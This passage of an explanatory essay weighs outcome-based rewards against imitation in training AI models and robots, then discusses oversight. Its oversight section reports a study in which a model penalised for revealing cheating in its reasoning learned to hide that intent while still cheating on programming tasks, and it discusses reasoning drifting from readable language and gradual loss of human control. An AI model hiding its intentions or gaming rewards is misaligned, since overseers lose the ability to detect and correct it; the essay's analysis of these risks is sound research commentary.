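Training mainly on outcomes also requires outcomes that can be measured. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks among the tasks that lack a reliable automatic check. Such tasks can have several good results, and the best one may depend on taste, context or effects that appear much later.

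Advice is also hard to judge by its outcome. A user who asks whether to leave a job could report a year later how things went, which would be a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense. But the user never sees how the other choice would have turned out, so a good report may reflect luck, or a situation in which either choice would have gone well.

Researchers have tried several substitute rewards, including the model's own confidence and the agreement among its answers. Rewarding agreement works if the most common answer is usually right. If most attempts make the same mistake, rewarding agreement reinforces it. Low-temperature sampling similarly amplifies an error that most demonstrators share. Yang and colleagues warn that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the easier it is to exploit.

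Yang and colleagues also distinguish between the reward and the tasks. Even if a program scores its answers perfectly, a model can become too good to learn from its current tasks, so it needs new ones that are hard enough to teach it something but not impossible. Their survey describes five levels, ranging from people judging every answer to tasks, environments and rewards that all develop together with the model and need little further human work. They describe the top level as an ideal, and even there people supply the objectives, the initial data and the safety constraints.

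### Robots still begin with imitation

Robotics is further from giving up demonstrations. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Kyle Vedder places the field at a stage that language models had passed by 2024. Developers train robots to imitate people, then collect corrections, as in DAgger. Nobody has recorded human movements on the scale of the internet. Recordings still help, and Vedder credits GPT-6 Astra's ability to control robots on basic tasks to pretraining on first-person recordings and on data from people operating robots.

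Trial and error is slow in the physical world. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A robot making one attempt a minute would need more than nine years to make that many, and someone would have to clean up after its failures. Vedder expects robots to practise in simulators based on real scenes instead, since people can't keep correcting a robot on every new task. If Sutton is right that no simulator can capture much of the world, robots trained this way will still have a lot to learn after they leave the simulator.

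Some tasks are too hard for people to demonstrate. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) had operators control a two-armed robot through a virtual-reality headset. The tasks were to move a plate of eight round tomatoes, to pass a marker from one hand to the other and stand it upright, and to pour wine into a glass. The operators nearly always failed, but they could explain what had gone wrong, such as the plate tilting.

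The researchers therefore had an AI coding agent write a program that intercepts each command from the operator to the robot and changes any command likely to cause a failure. After every ten attempts, the agent studied the recordings and revised the program. In one round, the marker stood upright in nine of ten attempts but fell over as the gripper let go. The agent added a phase in which the hand stays still while the fingers open, then moves straight up.

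Song and colleagues then trained policies to imitate the assisted demonstrations, including the failed ones. Each figure in the table comes from ten attempts:

| Task | Operator alone | Operator with an expert's program | Operator with the agent's program | Trained policy with the agent's program | Trained policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 0% | 20% | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Marker | 10% | 60% | 90% | 60% | 40% |
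| Wine | 0% | 60% | 90% | 60% | 40% |

The differences between the two programs could partly be luck, because there were so few attempts and the researchers chose the agent's best version using the same attempts they report. The improvement over unassisted operators is too large to explain this way.

Imitation can therefore work even when a person can't do the task alone, because the policy can copy a person and a program working together. But the robot never delivered the tomatoes without the program, so the policy hadn't learned everything the program contributed. Although the policy learned only by imitation, the method also depends on trial and error to improve the demonstrator first. The coding agent learned from successes and failures, and the researchers kept the version that succeeded most often.

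### What happens to oversight

Demonstrations keep a model close to what people do, which makes it easier to supervise. In an early essay, *Against Mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. This looks safe because the system does only what the user might have done anyway. But Christiano argued against relying on it, partly because people and machines have such different abilities that a machine may copy a person badly even when it could reach the same goal in its own way.

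A model rewarded for outcomes is not restricted to human behaviour, so it can find better strategies but is also harder to supervise. Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's supplies does something as strange as AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol. The person in charge has to decide whether to stop the agent before the result is known, and has no experience of similar decisions.

The same applies to written reasoning. A model that learns to reason from human text writes in a language its supervisors can read, but a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow the steps. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was a mild case. Silver and Sutton expect models to move much further from human language. They think it is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and that agents could discover more efficient ones, perhaps made of numbers instead of words. They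 acknowledge that moving away from human modes of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

Reasoning can also stay readable but become less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed that it meant to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model hid its intentions but still often cheated. The researchers therefore advised developers against putting strong pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. A penalty on the text caused this problem, which is different from the gradual drift that rewards for outcomes alone may allow.

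Christiano, who helped pioneer training on human feedback, has warned for years that advanced AI could take control away from people. His 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes one danger, that training makes systems very good at improving whatever people can measure, and the results gradually diverge from what people want. This is a forecast, not an experimental result, but the concern applies to any reward that only approximates what developers want, including many of the grounded signals that Silver and Sutton propose.

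Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks, since an agent that acts for long periods gives people fewer chances to step in. But they also see benefits, because an agent could notice that it was causing distress and change its behaviour, and developers could correct a bad reward before it did much damage. In their example of an agent that makes paperclips, signs of human concern would change the agent's goal before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that real experiments take time, which may slow AI systems that improve themselves.

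Correcting the reward works only if people notice the problem, so it has the same weakness as RLHF when a bad result looks good. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The need for physical experiments also does not slow progress in mathematics or programming, where an agent can get results from a computer.

Imitation has its own dangers, because human text contains lies, manipulation and bad arguments, and the imitation loss rewards a model for predicting them too. Silver and Sutton point out that a model trained on the reasoning of experts from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things, and one trained on experts from 1,000 years ago by the will of God. People gave up such explanations by testing ideas against the world. A supervisor today can often recognise a lie or a sales trick from experience, but would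 find it much harder to notice a false assumption they share. A model that had learned to reason like the supervisor would probably make the same assumption.
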